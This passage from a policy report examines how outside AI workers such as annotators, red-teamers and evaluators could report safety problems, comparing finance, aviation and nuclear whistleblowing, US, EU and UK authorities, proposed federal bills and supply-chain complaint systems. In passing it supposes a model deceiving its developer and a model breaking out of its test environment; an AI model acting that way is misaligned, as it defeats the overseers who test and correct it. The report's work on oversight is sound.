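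People who report get a receipt but don't normally get a decision on their report. They can read about hazards in NASA's monthly newsletter and public database. This works reasonably well for a pilot who wants others to learn from a mistake, but it would frustrate someone who wants the authorities to stop a dangerous practice.

### Finance

The SEC has paid for information since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person can receive an award if she:

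- came forward before the SEC or certain other authorities asked her about the matter;
- gave it original information, from her own knowledge or analysis; and
- helped it to win a case with penalties of more than a million dollars.

An SEC whistleblower award is between 10 and 30 per cent of the money that the authorities collect. The whistleblower doesn't have to work for the company or live in the United States. A self-employed red-teamer or an annotator in Nairobi could qualify with evidence that a developer had deceived its investors. Companies cannot receive awards. The SEC also bans the use of confidentiality agreements to block reports, which makes it easier for outsiders to come forward.

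SEC rules generally deny whistleblower awards to compliance staff, internal auditors and outside accountants for information they learned through that work. There are exceptions, for example when 120 days have passed since the person told the company's audit committee or chief compliance officer. The exclusion is meant to stop auditors from bypassing the company's own checks in the hope of a reward. If Congress created a similar programme for AI, outside evaluators would be the nearest equivalent to auditors, and copying the exclusion could deny awards to the people most likely to see a concealed test result.

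Reporting inside the company first can raise an award, while taking part in the wrongdoing or waiting too long to report can reduce it. The SEC cut eight awards for delay in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

#### Awards have fallen since 2023

Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Awards | People |
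|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026, to August 10 | $88 million | 25, not counting two orders with no published amount |

Wang's headline doesn't match these figures. The average award in 2026 was about 3.5 million dollars, up from 1.25 million in 2025. But three people received 77 million dollars of the total, and the other 22 averaged about half a million each. Wang writes for a news site that campaigns for whistleblowers, and she quotes a campaigner who says small awards and "overly technical denials" have weakened the programme.

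Few people who claim an SEC whistleblower award receive one. In fiscal 2025 the SEC refused awards to 275 people and granted them to 48. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them, which means far fewer than 27,000 people used the programme.

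Awards also come late, because the SEC has to win its case, decide on the award and collect the penalty before it can pay. One whistleblower who had substantially advanced an investigation received nothing at the time of the award because the SEC had not collected any money. The fund that pays whistleblowers paid out 170 million dollars in fiscal 2025, almost three times the value of that year's new awards, which suggests that much of the money went to people granted awards in earlier years. An annotator who lost her job after reporting couldn't count on an award to pay her rent.

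### The parts of a working system

The three industries share five useful features, though each industry is stronger in some than in others. The last column shows whether a system for AI could have each feature without a sector regulator.

| Feature | Nuclear | Aviation | Finance | Possible without a sector regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written standard | NRC safety rules | FAA safety rules | Securities law | Yes, if lawmakers write one |
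| Power to inspect | NRC inspectors, some based at the plants | FAA inspectors | SEC investigators, who can demand records | Only if lawmakers give it to another authority |
| Staff who understand the subject | Engineers and safety culture specialists | FAA specialists, and NASA analysts who have worked in aviation | Investigators who specialise in financial cases | Yes |
| Protection that follows the work | Contractors' and subcontractors' employees | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Employees of listed companies' contractors, under Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, through employment law |
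| Feedback to the person reporting | The outcome of each concern | A receipt from NASA and published lessons | A decision, if the person claims an award | Yes, but it may have no result to report |

**A written standard** lets an inspector check a report without arguing about how much danger is acceptable. The welder only has to show that nobody inspected the welds. The annotator whose team lead told her to mark borderline answers about toxic chemicals as harmless has no comparable rule to cite. She would have to persuade an official that the instruction was dangerous, and the developer could reply that its overall error rate was low. Lawmakers can write standards into legislation, as the EU did in the AI Act, but developers' tests change faster than laws do.

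**The power to inspect** depends most on having a regulator. It can also protect the person reporting, because if inspectors visit regularly, the company need not know that anyone complained. If an official could go to the supplier and read the project's guidelines, the annotator's description of the instruction might be enough. Without that power, the official has to ask the company for its version or rely on whatever the annotator managed to keep.

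**Expert staff** don't have to work for the regulator, as NASA's analysts show. An independent body could hire people who know how developers train and test models. It would need enough money to handle the reports, and NASA's experience suggests that the number of reports can grow much faster than the budget.

Lawmakers can protect workers whichever company employs them by defining the employer broadly. Congress extended AIR21 to aircraft suppliers by changing the law's wording, without creating a new agency, and it could do the same for an AI developer's suppliers. Someone would still have to enforce the protection. In nuclear power, the Labor Department can restore a worker's job while the NRC deals with the safety problem.

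Feedback can be as simple as a letter, but the NRC's letter is useful because inspectors or investigators may have checked the facts. A body that can't inspect or investigate could acknowledge a report quickly and still have nothing to tell the person who made it six months later.

An AI version of NASA's reporting system would be the easiest of these schemes to set up without a regulator. It could accept reports from every kind of outside worker, remove their names and publish recurring faults. However, NASA's system relies on the FAA to fund it, to promise not to punish people who report, and to use its authority to act on alerts. An AI version would need other funding and the same promise from each developer and supplier, and developers could ignore its alerts.

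## Who receives reports about AI when no regulator is responsible for it?

In the European Union, workers who see something unsafe in the development of a powerful AI model can report it to an office that enforces a law on AI. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they have to find an authority that enforces some other law that happens to cover the problem. Several authorities will accept such a report, but few have a duty to investigate it.

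| Authority | Who can report | On what | What it can compel | Must it look into a worker's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Anyone, by hotline | Possible breaches of law, and catastrophic AI risks | Documents and answers, and penalties through the courts | It must refer hotline calls to the right authority |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Very little | No |
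| New York attorney general | People with inside knowledge, by web portal | Unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies | Documents and answers, and penalties through the courts | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | Deceptive and unfair business practices | Documents and answers, and court orders | No |
| SEC | Anyone | Breaches of securities law | Documents and answers, and penalties | No |
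| OSHA | Mainly employees | Dangers to people at work | Access to the workplace, and fines | Sometimes, if an employee complains in writing |
| Member of Congress | Anyone | Anything | Nothing alone, though committees can issue subpoenas | No |
| EU AI Office | People who learned of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act, mainly by developers of general-purpose models | Documents, access to models, and fines | It promises to follow up |
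| National authorities in the EU | People who learned of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law in the authority's field | Depends on the authority | Yes |
| UK regulators on the official whistleblowing list | Workers | Matters in each regulator's field | Depends on the regulator | No general duty |

### California

SB 53 lets certain safety staff report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. The state's Labor Code lets anyone else with information about a possible breach of state or federal law call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. A freelance red-teamer can use it, although California law would probably not protect her if she lost her contract for calling.

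The attorney general's office must pass hotline calls to the appropriate authority. A complaint about wages can go to the labour commissioner, but there may be no appropriate authority for a report that a model explains how to make a nerve agent. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

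The office can do much more if the developer has broken SB 53 itself, because it can then ask a court for penalties of up to a million dollars per violation, so it helps for a caller to check whether the danger contradicts something the developer has published. Reporting that the model gave dangerous answers in tests is only a warning, but if the developer's safety report says the model refuses those questions, the caller can report a possible breach of the law.

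The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives reports of critical safety incidents. Developers must report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the office will accept a report from a supplier's annotator, even one in Nairobi.

Few of the problems that an annotator sees would count as incidents, though. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or loss of property, and a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The main exception, which requires no actual harm, is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The annotator whose team lead told her to mark borderline answers about toxic chemicals as harmless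 would have no incident to report until someone used such an answer to cause a disaster.

The office must review the developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. LawAI adds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its practices. A worker could then go back to the attorney general if the developer had hidden an incident, but an outside worker would rarely know whether the developer had reported it, while an engineer at the developer can ask the colleague who files the reports.

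SB 53 requires both offices to publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in January 2027. Until then, there are no figures on how many people have reported or how the state responded.

### New York

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. Her request is the clearest invitation to AI workers from any US authority so far. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm warns companies to expect complaints from contractors as well as current and former employees.

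James invited reports of unsafe conduct, but the laws she can use at present mostly concern other things. The summary lists these:

- The state's SHIELD Act requires companies to protect New Yorkers' personal data with reasonable security.
- The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking and other unauthorised access to computers.
- The office also has a broad power to bring civil cases over breaches of the law.

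An annotator who found New Yorkers' bank statements in a badly secured training set would have a good case to report. So might a contractor who knew that a developer had broken into a website to collect data. The annotator with the toxic chemicals instruction would have a weaker one, unless the developer had misled its customers about the checks on its AI's answers.

New York's RAISE Act will strengthen the attorney general's position when it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and the attorney general will be able to sue those that don't. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office said it would also create an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. New York will then have specialists who read developers' reports, and workers will be able to dispute those reports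 through a separate portal. The attorney general has not published the number of complaints received through the portal.

### Federal agencies with their own laws

**The FTC** protects consumers from deceptive and unfair business practices. Anyone can report a company on its website. The FTC adds reports to a database that law enforcement agencies across the country can search, and it may open a case if it sees a pattern, but it doesn't resolve individual reports. A single report from an annotator is unlikely to look like a pattern, so she would do better to name the claim the developer makes to customers and explain how she knows it is false.

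**The SEC** accepts tips from anyone about breaches of securities law. It is unusually open to outsiders because it offers awards and prohibits confidentiality agreements that restrict reporting. On AI, it is mainly concerned with what companies tell investors. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere did much of the work by hand. Those contractors almost certainly knew that people were doing the work, and a tip from one of them would have fallen within the SEC's remit even though Nate was a private company.

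**OSHA** deals with dangers to workers. An employee can request an inspection by signing a written complaint, and OSHA must inspect if it finds reasonable grounds to believe that a violation threatens physical harm. This helps more with an overheated office than with trauma from moderating violent videos, and it doesn't cover risks to a chatbot's users. Independent contractors generally can't rely on it. OSHA also handles complaints of retaliation under the nuclear and aviation laws, but it doesn't investigate the nuclear or aviation fault itself.

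### Congress, the federal AI centre and the White House

A worker can write to any member of Congress about anything, as the Appen rater did about Google's Bard in 2023. One member can't compel a company to answer, but a committee can issue subpoenas, and its chair usually decides whether it does. Democrats will control those decisions when they take over both chambers in January 2027.

According to Lau and colleagues, the new Democratic majority and allied groups have signalled that their oversight will cover the safety incidents that AI companies disclose. A cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members, also plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry and government. A caucus is an informal group, so it would need a committee's help to demand documents.

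It is harder to tell which committee a worker should approach. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. If a worker writes to the wrong committee, it may be unwilling to pass the letter to a rival.

Most of the federal government's AI specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It tests models with the developers' agreement and works on voluntary standards. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CAISI cannot punish developers and has no known channel for workers' reports. A red-teamer could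 still email its staff, but with no promise of confidentiality and no reason to expect a reply.

Two later White House initiatives don't appear to have created a place where workers can report a breach. In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes and the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and all three safeguards are inside the companies or work for them. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

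### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a developer, which should include a supplier's annotator or an outside evaluator. They can write in any official EU language, attach files in common formats and leave out their names. The tool encrypts each report and gives the sender a secure inbox, where the AI Office can ask questions and send updates without learning the sender's identity.

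An inbox of this kind solves a problem with many anonymous reports, including the one at the Quad Cities nuclear plant that gave inspectors too little to check. But if only four people worked on a project, a developer that learned the details of a report could probably still work out who sent it.

The tool opened before August 2026, when the AI Act's protection for whistleblowers and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models both took effect. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, order the developer to change or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. No US authority has comparable powers over a model.

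The AI Office deals mainly with developers of general-purpose models. National authorities usually handle problems such as a carelessly built exam-grading system or a fault in a medical device. The AI Act required every member state to name its authorities by August 2025, but several missed the deadline. A worker in one of those countries may get a better response from its general whistleblowing office, such as the one at Germany's Federal Office of Justice.

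The Directive's deadlines for replying to a report apply to member states' authorities, so a worker may not be able to hold the AI Office to them. But the office promises to send updates through the tool. The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or what it did with them.

### The United Kingdom

British whistleblowing law relies on a government list of prescribed persons, mostly regulators, and the subjects each one handles. The list includes the data protection regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Health and Safety Executive and members of the House of Commons. None of them is listed specifically for AI.

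An annotator in Manchester could argue for reporting to the Health and Safety Executive, because its subjects on the list include risks to the public from people's activities at work, and rating a model's answers is work. But the executive is used to dealing with dangerous factories and building sites, and might reasonably doubt that it is responsible for a chatbot's answers. An MP is an easier choice, because MPs can receive reports on any subject the list assigns to someone else. However, an MP can only ask questions.

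The AI Security Institute would understand the problem better than either of them. It is a government research body that tests advanced models, usually with the developers' cooperation, but it is not a regulator and can't demand access to a model or fine a developer. It isn't on the list either, so a worker who reported to it would probably have to meet stricter conditions to be protected than if she had gone to a listed regulator. This gives workers a reason to avoid the body most likely to understand their reports.

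Regulators on the list must publish how many whistleblowing reports they receive each year and how many led to action. They don't have to count reports about AI separately, so these figures can't show whether any data worker has used the system.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government had published an update on its AI plans that listed no frontier AI bill.

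### What changes without a sector regulator

Much unsafe conduct in AI breaks no written rule. SB 53 partly fills the gap by holding large developers to their own safety frameworks, but developers can write these vaguely. If a framework doesn't mention how raters should treat borderline answers, the annotator's instruction won't breach it, however dangerous the result.

Jurisdiction is therefore very uneven. In the United States, a complaint about footage like that from Meta's smart glasses could go to the FTC, a state attorney general or both, and each may assume that another office is dealing with it. A complaint about the toxic chemicals instruction has the opposite problem, because an official at any of the US agencies could truthfully say that it wasn't their responsibility.

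Both countries have also separated technical knowledge from legal power. CAISI and the AI Security Institute have staff who can test whether a model gives useful instructions for a weapon, but they can't force a developer to allow the test. Attorneys general can force a developer to hand over its documents, but may have nobody who can tell whether the test results in them are alarming. LawAI recommends that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services get specialist expertise and work closely together, though they could still ask only for what the law allows.

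An outside worker is worst off when an authority can pass on or set aside her report without telling her. She doesn't know whether anyone is investigating, whether her report is sitting in a database, or whether she should try someone else. It makes sense for her to ask each authority for an acknowledgement, record the date, and tell each of them who else has the report. If she waits too long for a reply, she may miss the deadline for a retaliation claim.

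### Federal bills that would change where reports go

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Large developers would have had to report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have protected employees who blow the whistle. CAISI would still have issued only voluntary standards.

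The sponsors changed the recipient when they split up the draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to open a confidential channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents.

For outside workers, this channel has some advantages over California's. Under the bill, a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as an incident even if nobody was hurt. A red-teamer who watched a model break out of its test environment might therefore have something to report. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, which would give the same information to a second official who could sue. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days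 in California.

The channel also has serious gaps:

- The under secretary "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review the public's, much like the Office of Emergency Services in California.
- The public could report only incidents. A separate channel for catastrophic risks would be open only to large developers, so a contractor who had seen a concealed test result might have no incident to report.
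- The bill has no whistleblower section, so it would create a place to report without protecting anyone who used it.

The largest developers would also have to hire licensed verification organisations to assess their safety measures continually. These organisations could see unredacted records and talk to staff, and would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. An annotator's warning could have more effect if it went to one of these organisations than if it were filed with the public's reports, but the bill wouldn't require them to accept reports from workers.

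The commerce secretary could then suspend work on a model, at first for up to 45 days. Breaking such an order could cost a developer 10 million dollars a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so every urgent warning would depend on one cabinet member's judgement.

#### What would happen to the state channels

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised the clause as a three-year ban, but that limit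 comes from the June draft, and the July bill has no end date.

The attorneys general would keep their hotline and portal, because section 9 restricts obligations on developers and doesn't affect generally applicable laws. California's ban on retaliation against safety staff might also survive, since it isn't clearly a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. But New York's officials would have to handle complaints about misleading safety reports under the same general laws as before the RAISE Act.

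On June 16, 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the override from the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They feared that technology companies would use it in court against state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that, as written, the override would make it do more harm than good.

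The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller companies, and that some might leave states where compliance is too hard. This argument applies better to rules on chatbots and age checks than to frontier safety, since the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government 600 billion dollars by 2035. The estimate, which no independent body has confirmed, assumes that companies would adopt AI faster, and 561 billion dollars of it is the resulting extra tax revenue.

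Trahan's revised bill would leave stricter state laws in place, but she has released only a summary of it, on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but the state bans retaliation against safety staff, which the July bill does not. A court could reach a different answer by comparing the laws as a whole than by comparing them clause by clause. Workers in California might not know which duties applied until a court had ruled.

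The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement that federal rules can displace a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act, where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to do this. Political pressure can also stop a bill before it becomes law. Fiefia's own bill in Utah would have sent incident reports to a state AI office within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to reintroduce it.

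A narrower proposal would apply only to companies that sell to the Pentagon. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want AI companies with Pentagon contracts worth at least 100 million dollars to report security incidents such as stolen model weights within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. The companies would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. If a certification were false, a supplier's employee working on such a contract would have something definite to report.

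### One AI regulator, or the agencies that already exist?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator for the UK. This would help workers who report unsafe practices, because they would know where to send a report. Its officials could understand models and also have the legal power to inspect them, a power that neither the AI Security Institute nor CAISI has. The regulator would be more likely to notice that a rater at one supplier and a red-teamer at another had reported the same fault. It could also turn repeated reports into a written rule, so that the next person wouldn't have to argue from scratch that the practice was dangerous.

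The main objection to a single AI regulator is that AI is used in many industries, each of which needs different expertise. Assessing a report about a faulty diagnostic tool takes knowledge of medicine, and assessing one about a biased lending model takes knowledge of credit. A single regulator would either duplicate the work of the regulators in those industries or argue with them about who was responsible, so the worker might still face overlapping authorities. A new regulator also takes years to build. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two years later.

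Concentrating power in one regulator is also risky. If that regulator is friendly with developers, or answers to a government that wants fewer restrictions, workers have nowhere else to report. This could happen under the FRONTIER Act, because the commerce secretary would appoint the official who receives reports and could decide alone whether to suspend a model.

Existing agencies can act now because the FTC, the SEC and the attorneys general already have investigators and the power to demand records, and courts know the laws these agencies enforce. Having several agencies also makes it harder for one political appointee to bury a report. In the glasses case, privacy regulators responded to the news within weeks without relying on an AI law.

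They did so because the footage was a privacy problem. Existing agencies have much less authority over what happens inside a developer before a model's release, when no customer has been deceived and nobody has been hurt. Red-teamers and evaluators work mostly at that stage. Hiring more specialists would help the FTC understand their reports, but it would still have no law to enforce against a dangerous test result.

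For outside workers, the case for a new regulator is therefore strongest for the development and testing of the most capable models, and weak for AI in hospitals, banks and offices. The EU divides responsibility roughly this way between the AI Office and national authorities. In the United States, state attorneys general would be a useful second recipient of reports even if Congress created a federal regulator, because they don't answer to the president. Trahan's revised bill would probably keep more of that route open than the July version, depending on how she words it.

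## How could a reporting system reach every layer of the supply chain?

A developer could reach every outside worker by writing the same reporting rights into each contract in its subcontracting chain, and by helping to fund an independent body that steps in when the companies fail to act. Under this design, called multi-tier reporting, a worker can go to the supplier, the developer, the independent body or a public authority, and can turn to another if one fails. No AI developer appears to offer the full system, though OpenAI's supplier code contains several parts of it.

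### The five levels

| Level | Who may report | Deadline | What goes on record | Who knows the worker's name | When she can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Everyone on its projects, including subcontracted and platform workers | Receipt in 2 working days, answer in 14 days | Project code, date, problem and outcome | One officer outside the project, or nobody | From the start |
| Developer | Anyone who works on its systems, paid or unpaid | Receipt in 7 days, answer in 30 | The same, and what it did about the data or model | Its reporting team, but not the supplier | From the start |
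| Independent body | The same people, and suppliers in their own name | Receipt in 7 days, opinion in 30 | The report and the companies' answers | One caseworker | From the start |
| Public authority | Anyone the law allows | Set by law | Whatever the law requires | The officials on the case, or nobody | From the start, if the law allows |
| The public | Anyone | None | Whatever she publishes | The journalist, or nobody | When the other levels have failed or are too dangerous or slow |

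The suggested deadlines for the companies and the independent body are short because a developer can train a model on faulty labels within weeks.

The supplier can correct most faults fastest, so it makes sense to encourage workers to report there first. Requiring them to do so would send some of them to the manager who caused the problem. A subcontractor with ten staff probably has nobody outside the project to receive reports, so its workers could use the reporting channel of the supplier above it. The basic details of each report, without the worker's name, would go automatically to the independent body, so that a supplier couldn't hide a report by deleting it.

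**The developer** needs a reporting team that can stop colleagues from using a batch of data while the team investigates a complaint about it. Developers could copy some of the procedures set up under Germany's supply-chain law, which requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers. BVG's *Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG): Verfahrensordnung bei Beschwerden* (2024) describes the one used by Berlin's public transport company. A compliance officer or ombudsperson receives the complaint, the human rights officer checks whether it is plausible, and the responsible department investigates and plans a remedy. BVG acknowledges a complaint within seven days but allows about six months for the whole procedure, which would be too slow for a model due for release next month.

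The independent body would keep a confidential list that matches project codes to developers, so an annotator who knows only the code could still reach the right company. It could also warn other developers that use the same supplier. Bommasani and colleagues recommend similar routing for flaws that outside testers find, because several models often share a weakness.

The body should also have to pursue a concern until the developer resolves it or refuses to. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed this for staff of a hypothetical government AI project, along with a surrogate who would speak for the person who raised the concern. A caseworker could do the same for an annotator by questioning the developer's engineers on her behalf. The developer could still identify her if she were the only person who could have known the facts.

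A public authority follows its own law, so a contract can't set its deadlines or give it powers. The companies can only promise not to obstruct reports to it. A worker can reasonably wait three months, the usual limit for national authorities in the EU, before going further. To be protected, she must also meet the conditions of the whistleblower law that covers her. In New York, for example, she must normally tell her employer first, even if her contract doesn't require it.

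**Going public** is the last resort. Gitau and colleagues propose that US law protect it in three situations:

- She has already reported, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that the official routes would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

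They exclude classified information and acknowledge that protecting employees who go straight to the public would be new in the United States. Without waiting for Congress, a developer could promise not to enforce its confidentiality agreements in these situations. The promise should not cover publishing private footage or working instructions for a weapon, since a worker can describe these without publishing them.

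### What the contracts have to say

The developer has no contract with most of the people at the end of the chain, so its contract with the supplier has to require the supplier and every subcontractor to include the same terms in their own subcontracts. The supplier should name its subcontractors to the developer, and the developer should refuse work from any company that hasn't accepted the terms. The duty should cover every company in the chain, not only the "relevant" ones as in OpenAI's code.

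**A notice of rights** has to reach workers before their first task, in a language they read well. On a platform it could appear beside the confidentiality agreement, and afterwards on the task page. It could be as short as this:

> You can report a safety problem on this project to your company, to the company that ordered the work, or to the independent body named below. You do not have to tell your manager first. Your confidentiality agreement does not stop you from reporting to any of them or to a public authority. Nobody may dismiss you, close your account or give you less work because you made an honest report. Your project code is below.

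**The ban on retaliation** has to cover the ways companies can punish outside workers, including dismissal, closed accounts, empty task queues, lower ratings, removal from a project and warnings to other suppliers not to hire them. If any of these happens within 90 days of a report, the company should have to prove it had another reason, as California law already requires of employers. When a platform closes a worker's account, it should keep the records, which the worker may need as evidence.

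The ban must also apply to the developer. A developer that ends a supplier's contract within 90 days of a report about the project should give the independent body its reasons in writing, with evidence. Nobody outside Meta and Sama can tell whether Meta ended their contract because of the smart-glasses story, but this rule would at least have required Meta to explain its decision to a neutral body. The body could order compensation for the workers, but it couldn't force a developer to keep buying labels it no longer wanted.

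The right to audit a supplier lets the developer check a report without relying on the supplier's word. It should let auditors see the log of label changes and records of who received which tasks, and interview workers privately. Regular audits of randomly chosen teams would also help hide who had reported, as routine inspections can in other industries.

A developer could undermine the reporting system by fining a supplier for every defect, because the supplier would have a reason to hide them. The contract should therefore treat a fault the supplier reported and corrected much more lightly than one it concealed. It should also let workers enforce the retaliation ban themselves, for example by asking the independent body for a binding decision. Otherwise, an annotator would depend on the developer to enforce the contract for her.

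### What happened in garment factories

Clothing brands are in much the same position as AI developers. They don't employ the people who sew for them, but their orders keep the factories open. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, brands and global unions signed a binding safety agreement. Its successor, the International Accord, had 300 signatory brands in September 2026.

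In Bangladesh a separate body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has run the complaints system since June 2020. According to the International Accord's *Statement* (2025), workers have filed more than 4,000 health and safety complaints, confidentially or anonymously. Some got their jobs back, and others received maternity pay, sick leave or compensation for injuries. This is considerable evidence that workers at the bottom of a supply chain will use a channel their employer doesn't run, and that complaining can get results. But the Accord is describing its own system, and it doesn't say how many complaints led to a remedy.

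The system also had to turn away many complaints about matters such as wages and severance pay because it covered only health and safety. The Accord planned to accept such complaints from November 2025, starting with more than 50 brands and 1,000 factories. By February 2026 it had paused the expansion. It now plans to begin with selected brands and factories to make sure they are ready and to prevent duplication.

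A reporting system for AI would face the same problem, since rushed ratings can lead to both a labour complaint and a safety report. The independent body should accept both and send the labour complaint to someone who can deal with it. The safety report would be harder to check than one from a garment factory. An inspector can see a locked fire exit, but two careful annotators may disagree about whether an AI model's answer is dangerous.

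### What happened under Germany's supply-chain law

Since January 2023 the German law has required large companies to run complaint procedures that people affected along their supply chains can use. Those people can also complain to BAFA, the federal office that enforces the law. In answers to parliament, the Bundesregierung (2025), Germany's federal government, put the number of companies covered at about 5,200 and gave these figures for BAFA up to September 2025:

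| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 557 |
| Formal applications by people who said the violation affected them | 282 |
| Tips, which give the sender no right to an answer | 275 |
| Share of complaints outside the law's scope | 76 per cent |
| Complaint cases that BAFA took up and closed | 46 |
| Complaint cases that BAFA took up and still had open | 28 |
| Orders or fines in those cases | 0 |

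Complaints may achieve something even when no order follows, since a company may correct a problem to avoid one. The supermarket chain Aldi paid compensation to workers at a Costa Rican banana supplier who had complained about low pay and harmful practices, according to taz's *Pflichten für Unternehmen*. But successes seem to be uncommon. The German charity Brot für die Welt's study *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz* found that most companies handled complaints in ways the complainants couldn't follow. In one case, constructive dialogue did improve workers' conditions.

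Few complaints came from the countries where data work is done. Of the 282 applications, 170 came from Germany, ten from India, one from the Philippines and one from Kenya. The opposition MPs who asked for the figures argued that workers abroad often can't know which German company they are producing for, because companies don't have to disclose their suppliers and BAFA doesn't publish a list of the companies covered. The government denied that this kept people from complaining, and pointed to information it had published in several languages. Annotators who know their client only by a nickname would have the same difficulty, so the notice of rights needs a project code.

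BAFA also makes people choose between anonymity and an answer, since anonymous complainants get no feedback, according to its *Submit a Complaint* page. Complainants must also be directly affected by the violation or its effects, so an annotator who saw a danger to a chatbot's users might not qualify. She could send a tip instead, as 275 people had done, 231 of them anonymously, but she would have no right to learn what happened to it. Pitz, an expert who gave a written statement to the Bundestag, also listed fear of reprisals among the weaknesses of BAFA's procedure. An encrypted inbox like the EU AI Office's would let people stay anonymous and still get an answer.

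Support seems to make a large difference. Among complaints within the law's scope, 53 came from affected people with visible help from a union or nonprofit, and 13 from affected people without it. Unions and nonprofits may choose the strongest cases, so this doesn't show that their help made a complaint succeed, but it suggests that few workers manage to bring a relevant complaint alone.

The German system has also weakened since the government changed. In September 2025 the economics ministry told BAFA to impose fines only for serious allegations. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* accuses the ministry of systematically weakening BAFA's checks, and taz cites the broadcaster's finding that only 38 of the responsible department's 101 posts were being used to enforce the law in July 2026. The governing parties want to limit the law to about 150 companies, according to taz's *Reformpaket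 der Koalition*. Workers whose contracts also included their rights under the law would keep those rights after such a change, at least until the developer rewrote its terms.

### Who already helps workers?

Several independent organisations do part of the work that the proposed body would do:

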